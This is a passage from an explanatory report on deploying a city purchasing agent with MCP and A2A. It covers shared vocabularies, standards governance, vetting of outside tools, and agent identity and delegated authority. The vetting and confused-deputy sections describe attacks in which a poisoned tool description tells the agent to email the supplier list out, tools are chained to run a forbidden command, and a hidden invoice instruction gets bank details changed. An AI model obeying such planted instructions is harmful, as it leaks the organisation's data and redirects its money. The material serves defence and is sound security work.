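- the legal name of the provider and of the agent's principal, with a contact who can act quickly
- the component's address and the protocol versions it accepts
- a digital fingerprint of the description that the registry reviewed, so that buyers can detect silent drift
- the commitments the agent can make, such as binding quotes up to 20,000 euros
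- who checked the entry, on what evidence, and when the check expires
- its status: active, suspended or retired

The first and third items are mostly technical, and existing cards come close to supplying them. The rest require work by someone outside the provider, which costs money. A marketplace that charges suppliers for these checks may drive away small ones, so it could use lighter checks for an agent that only answers questions than for one that can commit its principal to a sale.

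A suspension takes effect only when buyers check the seller's entry again. MCP servers now specify how long clients may reuse a list of tools, and the specification's example is five minutes. If the marketplace let buyers reuse its entries for a day, a suspended seller could keep receiving orders for up to a day.

### When two organisations read "deadline" differently

The confusion between dispatch and delivery dates can make an order late. Suppose the buying agent's request includes a field called `deadline` with the value 2026-11-30, a Monday. The city means that the chairs must be in the library by that day, but the supplier's order system has always used the field for the last day on which goods may leave the warehouse. Delivery takes four working days. The selling agent accepts the request, and the chairs leave on Monday and arrive on Friday, 4 December, after the library has held its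 opening event without them.

None of the standards in the walkthrough would catch this, because the field holds a valid date, the A2A task ends as completed, and both sides log the same value.

The MCP specification's own examples show the same gap. One weather tool returns a temperature as a plain number, and only the free-text description mentions Celsius. Another example on the same page reports 72°F. If a server put that 72 in the number field, the result would pass validation, and the client would read it as 72 degrees Celsius.

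Language models can make such errors less regular. A model may work out which date the buyer means from the rest of the request, but Beheshti and colleagues call such matching probabilistic and unverified. If a selling agent guessed right on 95 percent of orders, it would get 10 of every 200 wrong, yet a trial of ten orders would have about a 60 percent chance of showing no error (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

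The most direct remedy is a common vocabulary. The marketplace could replace `deadline` with `dispatch_by` and `deliver_by`, and define `deliver_by` as the last day goods may reach the buyer's address. Agreeing on words takes time, so it makes sense to begin with dates, units, quantities and tax, where a misreading quickly costs money. MCP has a small vocabulary for describing how tools behave. Its four standard hints mark whether a tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a provider can use the agreed words to make false claims.

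Software can then enforce the vocabulary. The marketplace would reject any request that contains `deadline` or lacks `deliver_by`. Since July 2026, MCP schemas may include conditions, so a tool could require a delivery date only when the supplier delivers the goods. But the specification only recommends that clients check results against the output schema, so the city has to make sure its harness does. The schema language also can't compare two dates, so a few lines of ordinary code have to check that the promised arrival is no later than `deliver_by`.

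Joint tests show whether the two sides have understood the definitions. The best test cases produce different results for different readings. For the chairs, the testers would choose a supplier with a four-day delivery time, send a request, and ask for the promised arrival date. They should repeat the test often if a model interprets the field. Joint tests also catch differences that the standards permit. Mastra's *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* gives the example of a client asking for a task that doesn't exist. A2A can run over several message formats, and one reports this error as NOT_FOUND while another reports it as −32001. A client written for only one format might miss the error in the other.

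Two traders would probably need only to rename the field and add the date check. A marketplace with dozens of suppliers also needs the published vocabulary. The warning signs are repeated disputes in which both sides' records agree, or staff who keep correcting orders by hand after every automatic check has passed.

### Who controls the standards

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google announced A2A in April 2025. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which launched in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A2A joined in August 2026, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by any single vendor. The foundation's *Projects* page also lists AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and Agent Skills, a format for packaging reusable expertise. OpenAPI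 has its own body, also under the Linux Foundation.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations in October, including Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. This suggests wide interest, but a specification's content depends more on who writes the proposals and maintains the code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) made its procedure for changes much more formal in 2026. Under the rules the project described when it announced the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), working groups discuss numbered proposals, and a proposal to change the standard cannot become final until the project has a matching conformance test. An active feature must first be deprecated, and at least twelve months must pass before it is removed. Before that, the Agentic AI Foundation notes, MCP had no formal removal policy, and breaking changes could arrive without warning.

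New MCP features can also start as optional extensions, each with its own maintainers and version numbers. This lets people try an idea without changing the core. But two products that both support MCP may still fail to work together if one relies on an extension that the other lacks.

The older internet bodies work on related problems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops internet protocols in working groups that anyone can join, and it decides by rough consensus instead of a vote. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops web standards, including PROV, a model for recording where data came from. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports less direct duplication between the two than their project names might suggest. One IETF group is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but it leaves enforcement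 and the identification of visiting software to others. Another, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites.

More efforts overlap in discovery. Agent Cards, the catalogue files, the Agent Name Service and AGNTCY's directory all address parts of it, and the Linux Foundation hosts all four. The IETF draft on agent discovery approaches it at the level of the internet, while Li and colleagues want networks themselves to register and find agents. Some of these efforts can work together, as the first links between the Agent Name Service and the others show, but a city would be taking a risk if it committed to one of them for ten years.

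MCP and A2A also overlap more than the usual division between tools and agents suggests. An optional MCP extension called Tasks now lets a server answer a call with a reference to long-running work, which the client can check on, update or cancel. A supplier could use it to offer its selling agent as a single MCP tool. The buyer's inventory would then list the supplier's agent as an ordinary tool, so the city should ask each provider what runs behind a tool rather than infer it from the protocol.

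### Adopting early or waiting

Beheshti and colleagues fear that without common standards the field will split into incompatible frameworks and proprietary protocols, as they say happened in distributed computing and cloud services. Xiong and colleagues add that interoperability depends on lasting procedures for managing versions, checking conformance and making changes, and they see value in putting a neutral body in charge of these procedures early. Common standards also help buyers. If every price-lookup firm offers an MCP server, the city can replace one firm with another without rebuilding its agent.

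Adoption is strong for MCP and harder to judge for A2A. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so this is not a count of users, but accounts of how agents reach tools mention no rival. The A2A project says more than 150 organisations support it and names supply chains and financial services among its uses. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Both figures could be right, since an organisation can support a standard without using it. The low figure is also consistent with Reid and colleagues' finding that agents rarely coordinated by design.

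The case for waiting is that early adopters have already had to deal with design problems and breaking changes. Earlier versions of MCP could use a session to tie a client to one running copy of a server, so an operator with many copies had to route each client back to the right one or make all the copies share session records. *Model Context Protocol Grows Up*, a trade press article, describes how painful this became at scale. The July revision removed sessions and broke compatibility with older software. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, presents it as the largest update since the protocol's launch, and PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reports that advertising technology companies had to rebuild servers. A2A also moved the standard address of the Agent Card and renamed its main operations and task states between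 the 2025 versions and version 1.0, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

Those who waited avoided some of this work. But the designers probably discovered the flaw in sessions because people had tried to run MCP at scale, so if everybody had waited, it might still be there. The project expects future revisions to be less disruptive, which is plausible given the new removal policy, though no serious disagreement has tested that policy yet.

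Lock-in can also return in places that an open protocol doesn't cover. The city could switch to another buying agent that supports MCP and A2A and still have its supplier list and approval history in one vendor's registry, in a format that no other product can read. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud platforms, which makes it easier to adopt but also gives customers a reason to accept whatever else those platforms include. Moving a standard to a foundation stops its inventor from closing it to competitors, but large companies can still employ more people to write proposals, and can update their products to a new version faster than a small supplier with one part-time developer.

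The city's choice is easiest where the standard is already common and a mistake would be simple to undo. It can use OpenAPI for the finance system and MCP for tools now. It can use A2A where the marketplace requires it, and treat the newer discovery standards as trials. Its spending limits and its definitions of terms such as `deliver_by` should be kept in its own systems, so that they remain in place if the protocol changes. Since a feature can disappear twelve months after the project deprecates it, a four-year contract for the buying agent should name the supported versions and require the vendor to pay for migration and to hand over the city's registry entries and task records in a format another product can read.

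## Vetting components from outside providers

An outside tool can follow a standard exactly and still be unsafe. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took a random sample of 400 locally installed MCP servers from the official registry. Only 195 started, but none of the 2,766 tools they offered had a serious error in its definition. Even a correct definition only shows how to call a tool, so users can't tell from it what the underlying code does. The city therefore needs its own way to decide which outside components its agent may use and to notice when one changes.

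### How an outside tool can do harm

Unsafe components often come from well-meaning providers who have made a mistake. Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, used to pass text from tool calls straight into Git commands. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) explains that an attacker who could influence this text, perhaps through prompt injection, could run commands on the developer's machine. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Poor input checking contributed to 18 of the 24 publicly reported MCP vulnerabilities in the paper's dataset.

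A tool can also inherit security problems from its dependencies, the packages of other people's code it relies on. The price-lookup tool might use a free currency-conversion package that one volunteer maintains. If an attacker takes over the volunteer's account and publishes a malicious release, every tool that automatically installs the newest release will run it. A shared package can also be dangerous without a takeover. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a package for connecting to remote MCP servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments.

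Tool poisoning puts hidden or misleading instructions in a tool's description, so it can work even if the code has no flaws. Because the description is already in the model's context, it can steer the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. For example, the description of `get_unit_price` might add that the agent must email the list of approved suppliers to a "validation" address before it places an order. The price tool would still return correct prices, and the agent would send the email with the city's own email tool. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) tried such attacks on agents built on four models. The attacks succeeded in 22.6 percent of runs, judged by records of the tool calls rather than the agents' own accounts.

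Finally, a tool may be safe when the city approves it and harmful a month later. Security researchers call this a rug pull when the change is deliberate. Silent drift is the broader term for any change in what a component advertises or where it connects while its name and identifiers stay the same. Most silent drift is probably innocent, such as a reworded description or a move to a new hosting company, but a buyer can rarely tell from outside whether a new address means the provider changed hosts or someone else took control of the component.

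### A census of the official registry

Kraishan (2026) downloaded the entire official MCP registry in August 2026 to measure how common these problems are, and published the results that September in *Same Name, Different Server*. The registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers and scanned it for 31 patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness.

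Pattern matching raises many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 for each kind of weakness that the scanner had found. The share that proved real is the scanner's precision. The most common finding was unauthenticated network exposure, which includes code that accepts connections from any network or switches off the check on who is calling. The scanner flagged it in 9.57 percent of servers. Of the 42 cases that Kraishan checked, 30 were real, a precision of about 0.71. The corrected rate is therefore:

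9.57% × 0.71 ≈ 6.8%

The same correction gives these results for the other weaknesses:

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependency with no fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching any web address on request | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Passing a caller's credential on to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
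| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Broader authority than the task needs | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Input that can run as a command | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | No cases to check | None |

Kraishan rates four of these as high severity: unauthenticated exposure, forwarded credentials, input that can run as a command, and tool poisoning. The scanner flagged at least one of them in 11.1 percent of servers, which falls to roughly 7.6 percent after correction.

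The true rate could be higher, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for problems the scanner missed. Kraishan checked 120 files that had passed the scan and found a real problem in two of them. One person did all the labelling, and some of the precision figures rest on very few real cases, such as 7 out of 42 for input that can run as a command. The scanner also read code without running it, so a server it flagged as exposed might be protected by a company's firewall.

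Other detectors give very different rates. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran several code analysers on 222 Python servers and found at least one weakness in 86 percent of them. Kraishan's comparable figure, before correction, is 15.2 percent. Much of this gap probably arises because the teams counted different things as weaknesses, so a buyer should be wary of any headline rate without a measured precision.

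Kraishan found that, of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or addresses, and 40.6 percent had done so silently. In 370 cases, or 4.2 percent, the server kept its identity in the registry while its address moved to a different host. MCP has no mechanism for telling existing users about such changes.

These percentages leave out servers that had published only one version and so could not show a change. Across the whole registry, about 17 percent of servers had silent drift and 1.7 percent moved to a new host. Nine in ten servers with silent drift had at least one edit to their description, and the study counts a corrected typo the same as a hidden instruction. Still, servers with silent drift had almost three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that immature development practices cause both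 the drift and the findings, which would make frequent unexplained changes an easily checked warning sign.

Popularity, by contrast, offered little protection. Kraishan measured it by the number of stars that users had given a server's code on GitHub, and found almost no correlation between stars and findings. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, at 7.5 percent, and the second-least popular tenth had the highest, at 18.6 percent, but the rest followed no clear order. Among servers of similar size and age, the popular ones were safer, but popular servers tend to contain more code, and larger servers had more findings. Recent maintenance and a published licence had no reliable effect.

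### The odds across twenty tools

A rate of 7.6 percent sounds tolerable for one tool. An agent may use many, however, and if an organisation picked 20 servers independently and at random, the chance of getting at least one with a high-severity weakness would be:

1 − (1 − 0.076)²⁰ ≈ 0.79

Organisations keep the tools that work and favour popular ones, so their choices are not random. Keeping only working tools changes the pool considerably, since 48.8 percent of Afsar's random draws started, compared with 66.7 percent of a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers. If false alarms are as common in the most popular tenth of the census as elsewhere, the corrected rate there is about 5.1 percent, and the chance that at least one of 20 picks is affected drops to about 65 percent.

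The choices are also not independent. If an office takes ten tools from one provider, the same coding habits go into all of them, so they are likely to share faults or be free of them together. For a given average rate, this makes it less likely that an office has any affected tool, but an office that has one probably has several. The 79 percent therefore shows how quickly small risks add up and is not a forecast for the city. A breach also requires somebody to find the weakness in an affected server and be able to reach it.

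### Tests on running servers

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested servers while they were running. In four rounds during July 2026, Padilla found 640 MCP servers on the public internet and tried attacks designed to do no damage on 414 of them. Padilla found 68 reportable vulnerabilities and checked each by hand. One document-search tool passed users' text to its database without checking it. Padilla sent it a search containing a condition that is always true and received a much larger reply than usual, which showed that the database had run the text as a command. Kraishan's method could not have confirmed this because it never ran the servers.

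Padilla also reports that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8 percent) lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to give a program access to their account without sharing a password. This figure is not directly comparable to the census's 6.8 percent for unauthenticated exposure. The census covers published code, including programs that run on a user's own computer and are never exposed to the internet. Padilla covered only remote servers, excluded those that rejected the tests, and counted those without OAuth. A server without OAuth may still restrict access by requiring a secret key.

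Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 7,973 live remote servers by authentication method in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. About 41 percent offered their tools with no authentication, 29 percent used a fixed token or key, and 30 percent used OAuth. In one round, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers, or 23 percent, let anybody call their tools. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues looked into were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database.

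Padilla's sample probably also over-represents experimental servers, since 41.6 percent of the servers in the third round had disappeared three days later. Padilla worked alone and has not yet measured the precision of the automatic tests, so the 68 hand-checked vulnerabilities are much more reliable than the totals for each type of flaw.

This matters most for tool poisoning, which Padilla's tests flagged on 47 of 414 servers and Kraishan's scanner on none of 14,353. Padilla's automatic tests may raise false alarms, while Kraishan's pattern matching would miss disguised wording. Kraishan also recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories, so the zero covers fewer than 14,353 servers. Crude poisoning is probably rare in the official registry, but nobody has a good estimate of how common subtle poisoning is.

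### An admission procedure

The city cannot tell from these averages whether its own price-lookup tool is safe. It needs a procedure for vetting every outside component before the agent can use it, and again when the component changes.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Tools that nobody approved or nobody needs | Faults inside a listed tool | Staff time to keep it current |
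| Source review | Unchecked input, careless settings, risky dependencies | Faults in how the provider runs the tool, or in code it withholds | A skilled reviewer, possibly for days |
| Sandbox test | Leaks, wrong answers and unexpected connections | Behaviour that starts later or needs a rare input | Building test systems and realistic fake data |
| Signed descriptions | Any later edit to the text that the agent reads | New behaviour behind the same words | Little, once the harness can check them |
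| Pinned versions | Unreviewed updates to installed code | Changes on the provider's own servers | Security fixes arrive later |
| Re-approval on change | Harmful changes that set off an alert | Changes that set off none | A steady flow of reviews |
| Removal | Further use of a tool known to be unsafe | Damage already done | Another way to do the tool's work |

A tool that only looks up prices can have a lighter source review than one that can make payments or send messages. Somebody should still read its description, because malicious instructions hidden there can lead the agent to misuse its other tools.

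Hao and Tan propose a bill of materials for MCP servers. In addition to names and version numbers, it records each tool's description and inputs, which inputs are sensitive, whether the tool brings in outside text or sends anything out, and what checks and logs exist. The city would add the tool's address, its dependencies and the staff member responsible for it. The easiest safeguard is to delete tools that nobody needs. Under the same assumptions as before, going from 20 random tools to 5 cuts the chance of at least one serious weakness from 79 to 33 percent.

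The inventory also helps reviewers find dangers that arise only when tools are combined. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones. An attacker can use the first tool to write a forbidden command into a file and the second to run the file. The researchers' analyser reported 27,123 possible flaws across 10,121 servers. Almost a third involved chains of tools like this, and they confirmed 19 of the 20 chains they tested by hand. They looked only for chains within a single server. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, but if the inventory lists six that bring in outside text and three others that can send data or make payments, the reviewer can start with the 18 pairs that join one of each.

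**Source review.** Scanners can start a review but should not decide it. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that one widely used scanner detected 4 of the 120 malicious servers built for the study. Scanners have probably improved since, but they also raise false alarms. Afsar cites a 2026 study in which manual checks confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts. Kraishan's precision figures suggest handling alarms differently by type. An alarm about a dependency with no fixed version can block a tool automatically, because that alarm is nearly always right. An alarm about input that can run as a command needs closer analysis first, since about five in six were false. If the provider will not show its code, the city can ask for an independent test report and rely more heavily on its own sandbox.

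**Sandbox test.** A sandbox is an isolated copy of the working environment with no access to real money or data. Testers can give the agent a fake supplier list, plant an instruction in a quote, and record all of the tool's connections. Hao and Tan found that some faults show up only in this kind of test, such as private text from one tool ending up in a message that another tool sends. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a tool misbehaves on 5 percent of inputs, 64 random test calls have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one such input (1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96). If it misbehaves on one input in a thousand, the chance is about 6 percent. A sandbox test would also miss a malicious tool that misbehaves only when it handles a real payment.

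**Signed descriptions.** The city needs to know that the agent receives the same text that the city's reviewer read, and a provider's signature doesn't guarantee this. After the review, the city can sign a fingerprint of the description and input format, which is a short code that changes if any character changes. The harness then loads the tool only if the fingerprint still matches. The reviewer still has to recognise a misleading description.

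Pinning means naming the exact release of a tool and of each of its dependencies, so that nothing updates until the city agrees. Kraishan also advises pinning the host that a remote tool connects to. Pinning works best for software the city installs itself. Afsar found that half of the registry's entries in August 2026 existed only as remote services, which the provider can change without sending anyone a new version.

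Even an installed tool pinned to one version can change its behavior, because it may call an online service that someone else updates. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 tools repeatedly with the same questions over eleven weeks, and 7 began to give different answers although their version numbers had not changed.

Pinning delays repairs along with every other update. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 real vulnerabilities in 45 servers and found that fixes took 37 days on average. A city that reviews updates once a quarter could add up to three months to that. Security fixes need a faster route, but they still need a test, because 4 of the 41 fixes that Shi and colleagues examined left the flaw open to attack.

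**Re-approval on change.** An office should suspend a tool when its fingerprint, version or host changes, until somebody has reviewed the change. The workload seems manageable. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official registry for 89 days and found that about 12 percent of entries changed within a month. At that rate, an office with 20 typical tools would see two or three changed entries a month. The number of reviews would be higher, because registry entries do not include the tools' own definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared successive releases of MCP servers and found that 54.6 percent of the original tools had been altered or dropped by the latest release.

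In Bharti's test on registry descriptions, re-checking only the 5 percent of servers with the most past changes caught about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. This method also cannot rank new servers. Bharti recommends a check whenever the fingerprint changes, plus a regular sweep of everything. New servers change the most, so waiting a couple of months before adopting one would avoid some of the work.

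A regular sweep can check a tool's behaviour as well as its text. Chen and colleagues store a tool's answers to a set of test questions at approval, then later repeat a secret selection of the questions and compare the answers. With 64 questions, an exact comparison rejected every substituted tool whose changes the stored questions could reveal. Two tools whose changes lay outside the stored questions passed every time, and the method cannot detect a tool that answers correctly while copying data elsewhere. The method also needs questions whose answers should stay the same. The city could not test its price tool by asking for today's average price, but it could ask for an item that does not exist and expect an error.

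**Removal.** The city should decide in advance what will make it drop a tool and who can authorize the removal. A deadline helps, because the unfixed vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues studied had been public for 92 days on average. Removal means blocking the tool in the harness, cancelling any credentials it holds, and finding the orders that relied on it. A tool that returns under the same name should go through the full admission process again.

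While waiting for a fix, the city could take the softer option of adding a warning to its own copy of the tool's description. Shi and colleagues combined such warnings with an instruction to the model to reconsider each call, and cut the success rate of their attacks from 57 percent to 0.04 percent. But they tested only GPT-4o, an old model, and the warning works only if the model follows it. That risk may be acceptable for a tool that looks up prices, but the city should switch off a tool that can make payments.

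Remote tools can also stop working without anybody removing them. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 73 to 52 percent in twelve weeks. The purchasing office therefore needs a person who can look up a price by hand, or staff will press for an unvetted replacement on the day the tool fails. Signs that the vetting procedure has broken down include a growing list of emergency exceptions for unvetted tools and a reviewer who approves every change within minutes.

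## Giving each agent an identity and limited authority

A buying agent whose tools have all passed vetting can still do harm if it signs in to the finance system with the wrong account. Before accepting an order, that system needs to verify which software is placing it, who runs the software, for whom it acts and what it may do. Each of these needs its own check. The system might correctly identify the city's buying agent when the agent isn't allowed to spend 4,400 euros, or receive a valid permission to spend that amount from a different program.

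### Borrowed accounts and long-lived keys

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a hurried purchasing team that lets its new agent use an existing service account (an account for software rather than a person) with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find contracts awarded without competition and renewals at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data clean-up, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. No named person is responsible for the agent, and its logs don't clearly show what happened.

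That case is hypothetical, but the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes real ones like it in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). It reports that private equity firms have run AI assistants that read files and email under a partner's login, and that insurers' agents have decided claims while signed in as human adjusters. Everything the agent did then appears in the logs as the person's action. The response relies on members' reports and gives no counts. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also describes the practice as common.

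An API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request, is little better. NIST points out that a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone with a copy can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Zhou and colleagues found that many remote MCP servers still rely on fixed keys or tokens. Agents also create a new way for keys to leak, because if a key is in the model's context, a prompt injection can get the agent to send it to an attacker.

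Tokens, which are credentials with an expiry date, help only if they expire soon. Members of the OpenID Foundation have seen companies store agent tokens that last four months. Suppose the city withdraws its agent's authority the day after issuing such a token. A service that checks only the signature and expiry date will keep accepting it for almost four months. It would accept a five-minute token for five minutes at most.

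Much of this happens because companies rush. The foundation's members say that companies give identity teams days rather than months to connect an agent. Deployers also could not control some of it, because most model providers still required API keys in March 2026. The city may therefore have to keep one fixed key for its model, stored where the model cannot read it. Signs that agents are borrowing identities include orders placed under the name of a clerk who is on holiday, one credential in use on two machines, and an agent still running after the employee responsible for it has left.

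### How the buying agent gets permission to spend

Two existing standards can answer most of the four questions. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program, or workload, a name that other systems can verify. OAuth works by issuing access tokens, which a program presents to a service to show what it may do. MCP already uses OAuth as its main way to authorise agents, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, note. For the librarian's 40 chairs, the two standards could work together like this:

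1. The city's server starts the buying agent. SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, checks facts about the new process, such as which machine it is on and which approved software package it came from.
2. SPIRE issues a certificate, valid for an hour, in the name `spiffe://city.example/buying-agent`, with a matching private key. Nobody has to store a password on the server.
3. The harness uses the certificate to sign in to the city's authorisation server, which holds the purchasing office's standing grant: 5,000 euros an order, 40,000 euros a month, approved suppliers only. The server returns a token for this task.
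4. The model selects the 110-euro quote. The harness hands in its token and asks for a narrower one, a step called token exchange. The new token permits one order of up to 4,400 euros, works only at the finance system and expires in five minutes.
5. The harness attaches the new token to the order, so the model never sees it. The finance system verifies the token and compares its limits with the order.

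The main fields of the final token correspond to the four questions:

| Question | Where the answer is | Value for the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | Actor field | The buying agent |
| Who runs it? | First part of the agent's SPIFFE name | The city |
| For whom does it act? | Subject field | The purchasing office |
| What may it do? | Permission, audience and expiry fields | Create one order of up to 4,400 euros, at the finance system, within five minutes |

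Basic OAuth expresses permissions as short labels, such as "create orders", which have no field for an amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured details like the 4,400-euro limit. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), requires the agent to sign each request with its private key, so a thief who copies a token from a log can't use it.

"Which software is this?" is the hardest of the four questions to answer exactly. If the city runs three copies of its agent and an attacker takes over one, a name shared by all three won't show which copy to stop. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends that each running copy have its own identity, tied to its code, configuration and policy. For higher-stakes work, it also recommends a signed list of approved code and model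 versions, and a check that the agent has loaded exactly those. A city that rents its model can check the code it runs itself, but has to rely on the provider's version label for the model.

Two agents with the same code and model can also behave quite differently if their instructions differ, and the OpenID Foundation knows of no standard way to express this difference in an agent's identity. The city could record any change to the buying agent's standing rules as a new version.

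Not every component needs all of these controls. The Coalition for Secure AI scales them to what an agent can do and what it can affect. An agent that answers public questions can use a short-lived account with narrow rights. One that handles money gets the full set, including token exchange and human approval for high-impact actions. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, would still tie every agent to an accountable owner. This takes little effort and would have made some of the work easier for Bradshaw's auditors.

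### The confused deputy

A program with more authority than the party making a request can use that authority to do something the party isn't allowed to do. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a folder that also contained a company's billing records. A user without access to those records asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The system did not tie the compiler's permission to the purpose for which it was granted.

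Suppose the city adds a reporting agent that can read every department's budget, and a librarian who may see only the library's budget asks it for the police department's overtime costs. If the finance system checks only the reporting agent's account, it will return the figures. A token that names the librarian as the subject and the agent as the actor prevents this, because the finance system can then release only what both may see. The Coalition for Secure AI wants this check at every step and again at the final tool or database, because checking only at the first step would let later steps apply the agent's wider rights.

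Naming both parties doesn't help when the agent itself is misled. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account number, and the buying agent obeys. The request reaches the finance system with the purchasing office as subject and the buying agent as actor. Both entries are correct, and if both parties may edit bank details, the change goes through. The supplier has used the city's authority without appearing in the token. The city's best protection is not to give the agent permission to edit bank details, since it doesn't need that permission to buy chairs.

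A different design avoids some of this confusion by making the requester supply the authority with the request. In a capability system, a credential names one resource and one action, and the program doing the work uses that credential instead of its own general rights. Hardy's user would have had no credential for the billing file, so he could not have passed one to the compiler. SpruceID, a company that builds digital credentials, has urged NIST to compare such credentials with OAuth delegation on scalability, security and operating effort. That comparison would be useful because the case for capabilities is strong in theory, but it is much less clear what it would take to run them across many companies.

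### Authority along a chain of agents

Suppose the buying agent passes the chair order to a specialist furniture agent that the city also runs. The purchasing office has authority from the city, the buying agent has it from the office, and the furniture agent has it from the buying agent. What the last agent may do is the intersection of all the grants in the chain, meaning only what every grant allows. Its authority ends when the first grant expires. If grant *i* allows the set of actions Gᵢ until time tᵢ, then after *n* grants:

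effective authority = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

expiry = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The Coalition for Secure AI states a version of the first part, that scope should narrow with each delegation and must never exceed what the delegator could do. The intersection rule also covers a grant that is too wide, as in the third row.

| Grant | Goods | Suppliers | Limit per order | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City to purchasing office | Any | Any registered supplier | 50,000 euros | 31 December |
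| Office to buying agent | Furniture and stationery | Adler, Birk, Corso | 5,000 euros | 30 November |
| Buying agent to furniture agent | Furniture and lighting | Birk, Corso, Dahl | 6,000 euros | 4 December |
| **Effective authority** | Furniture | Birk, Corso | 5,000 euros | 30 November |

The furniture agent can't buy from Dahl, even though its grant names Dahl, because the buying agent never had that right to pass on. It can't place an order on 2 December either. A service that checked only the most recent grant would allow both.

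Within the city, the authorisation server can work out the intersection at each token exchange and put the result in the new token, so the finance system needs to trust only that server. But if tokens last five minutes, a server outage longer than that stops every agent. Long tasks also depend on the server. A supplier may take three days to quote, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats authority that has to last through such delays as a separate use case. The city could keep the three-day grant on the server and issue short-lived tokens under it only when the agent has something to do.

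The rule limits each action but not the total. Suppose 6,000 euros of the month's budget remain, and the buying agent lets two specialist agents spend up to 5,000 euros each. If each places a 5,000-euro order, either order alone would be within every grant, but together they would come to 10,000 euros. The buying agent could instead limit each specialist to 3,000 euros, but then neither could use what the other left unspent. Keeping a single running total in the finance system works better, provided the system reserves the money before it accepts an order.

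The rule also doesn't cover agents working side by side. If one agent may edit bank details and another may make payments, an attacker who controls both can redirect money, which neither agent could do alone. Offices have long split such duties between two employees, and the authorisation server can do the same by refusing to issue both rights for one task. The OpenID Foundation uses the term "privilege accumulation" for a related danger, in which an agent that can impersonate several others gains all their rights.

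Longer chains leave more places for mistakes, so the Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to set a maximum depth for the chains they control. It also recommends that withdrawing a grant should cancel every grant below it, which matters most during an incident. Two levels of agents would probably be enough for the city.

### A valid order for the wrong chairs

The librarian's request said that the 40 chairs were for the children's reading room. The buying agent passed on only "40 chairs, under 5,000 euros", and the furniture agent ordered 40 bar stools from Birk for 4,400 euros. The order is useless, even though every token is valid and the purchase is for furniture, from a permitted supplier, below the limit and before the deadline.

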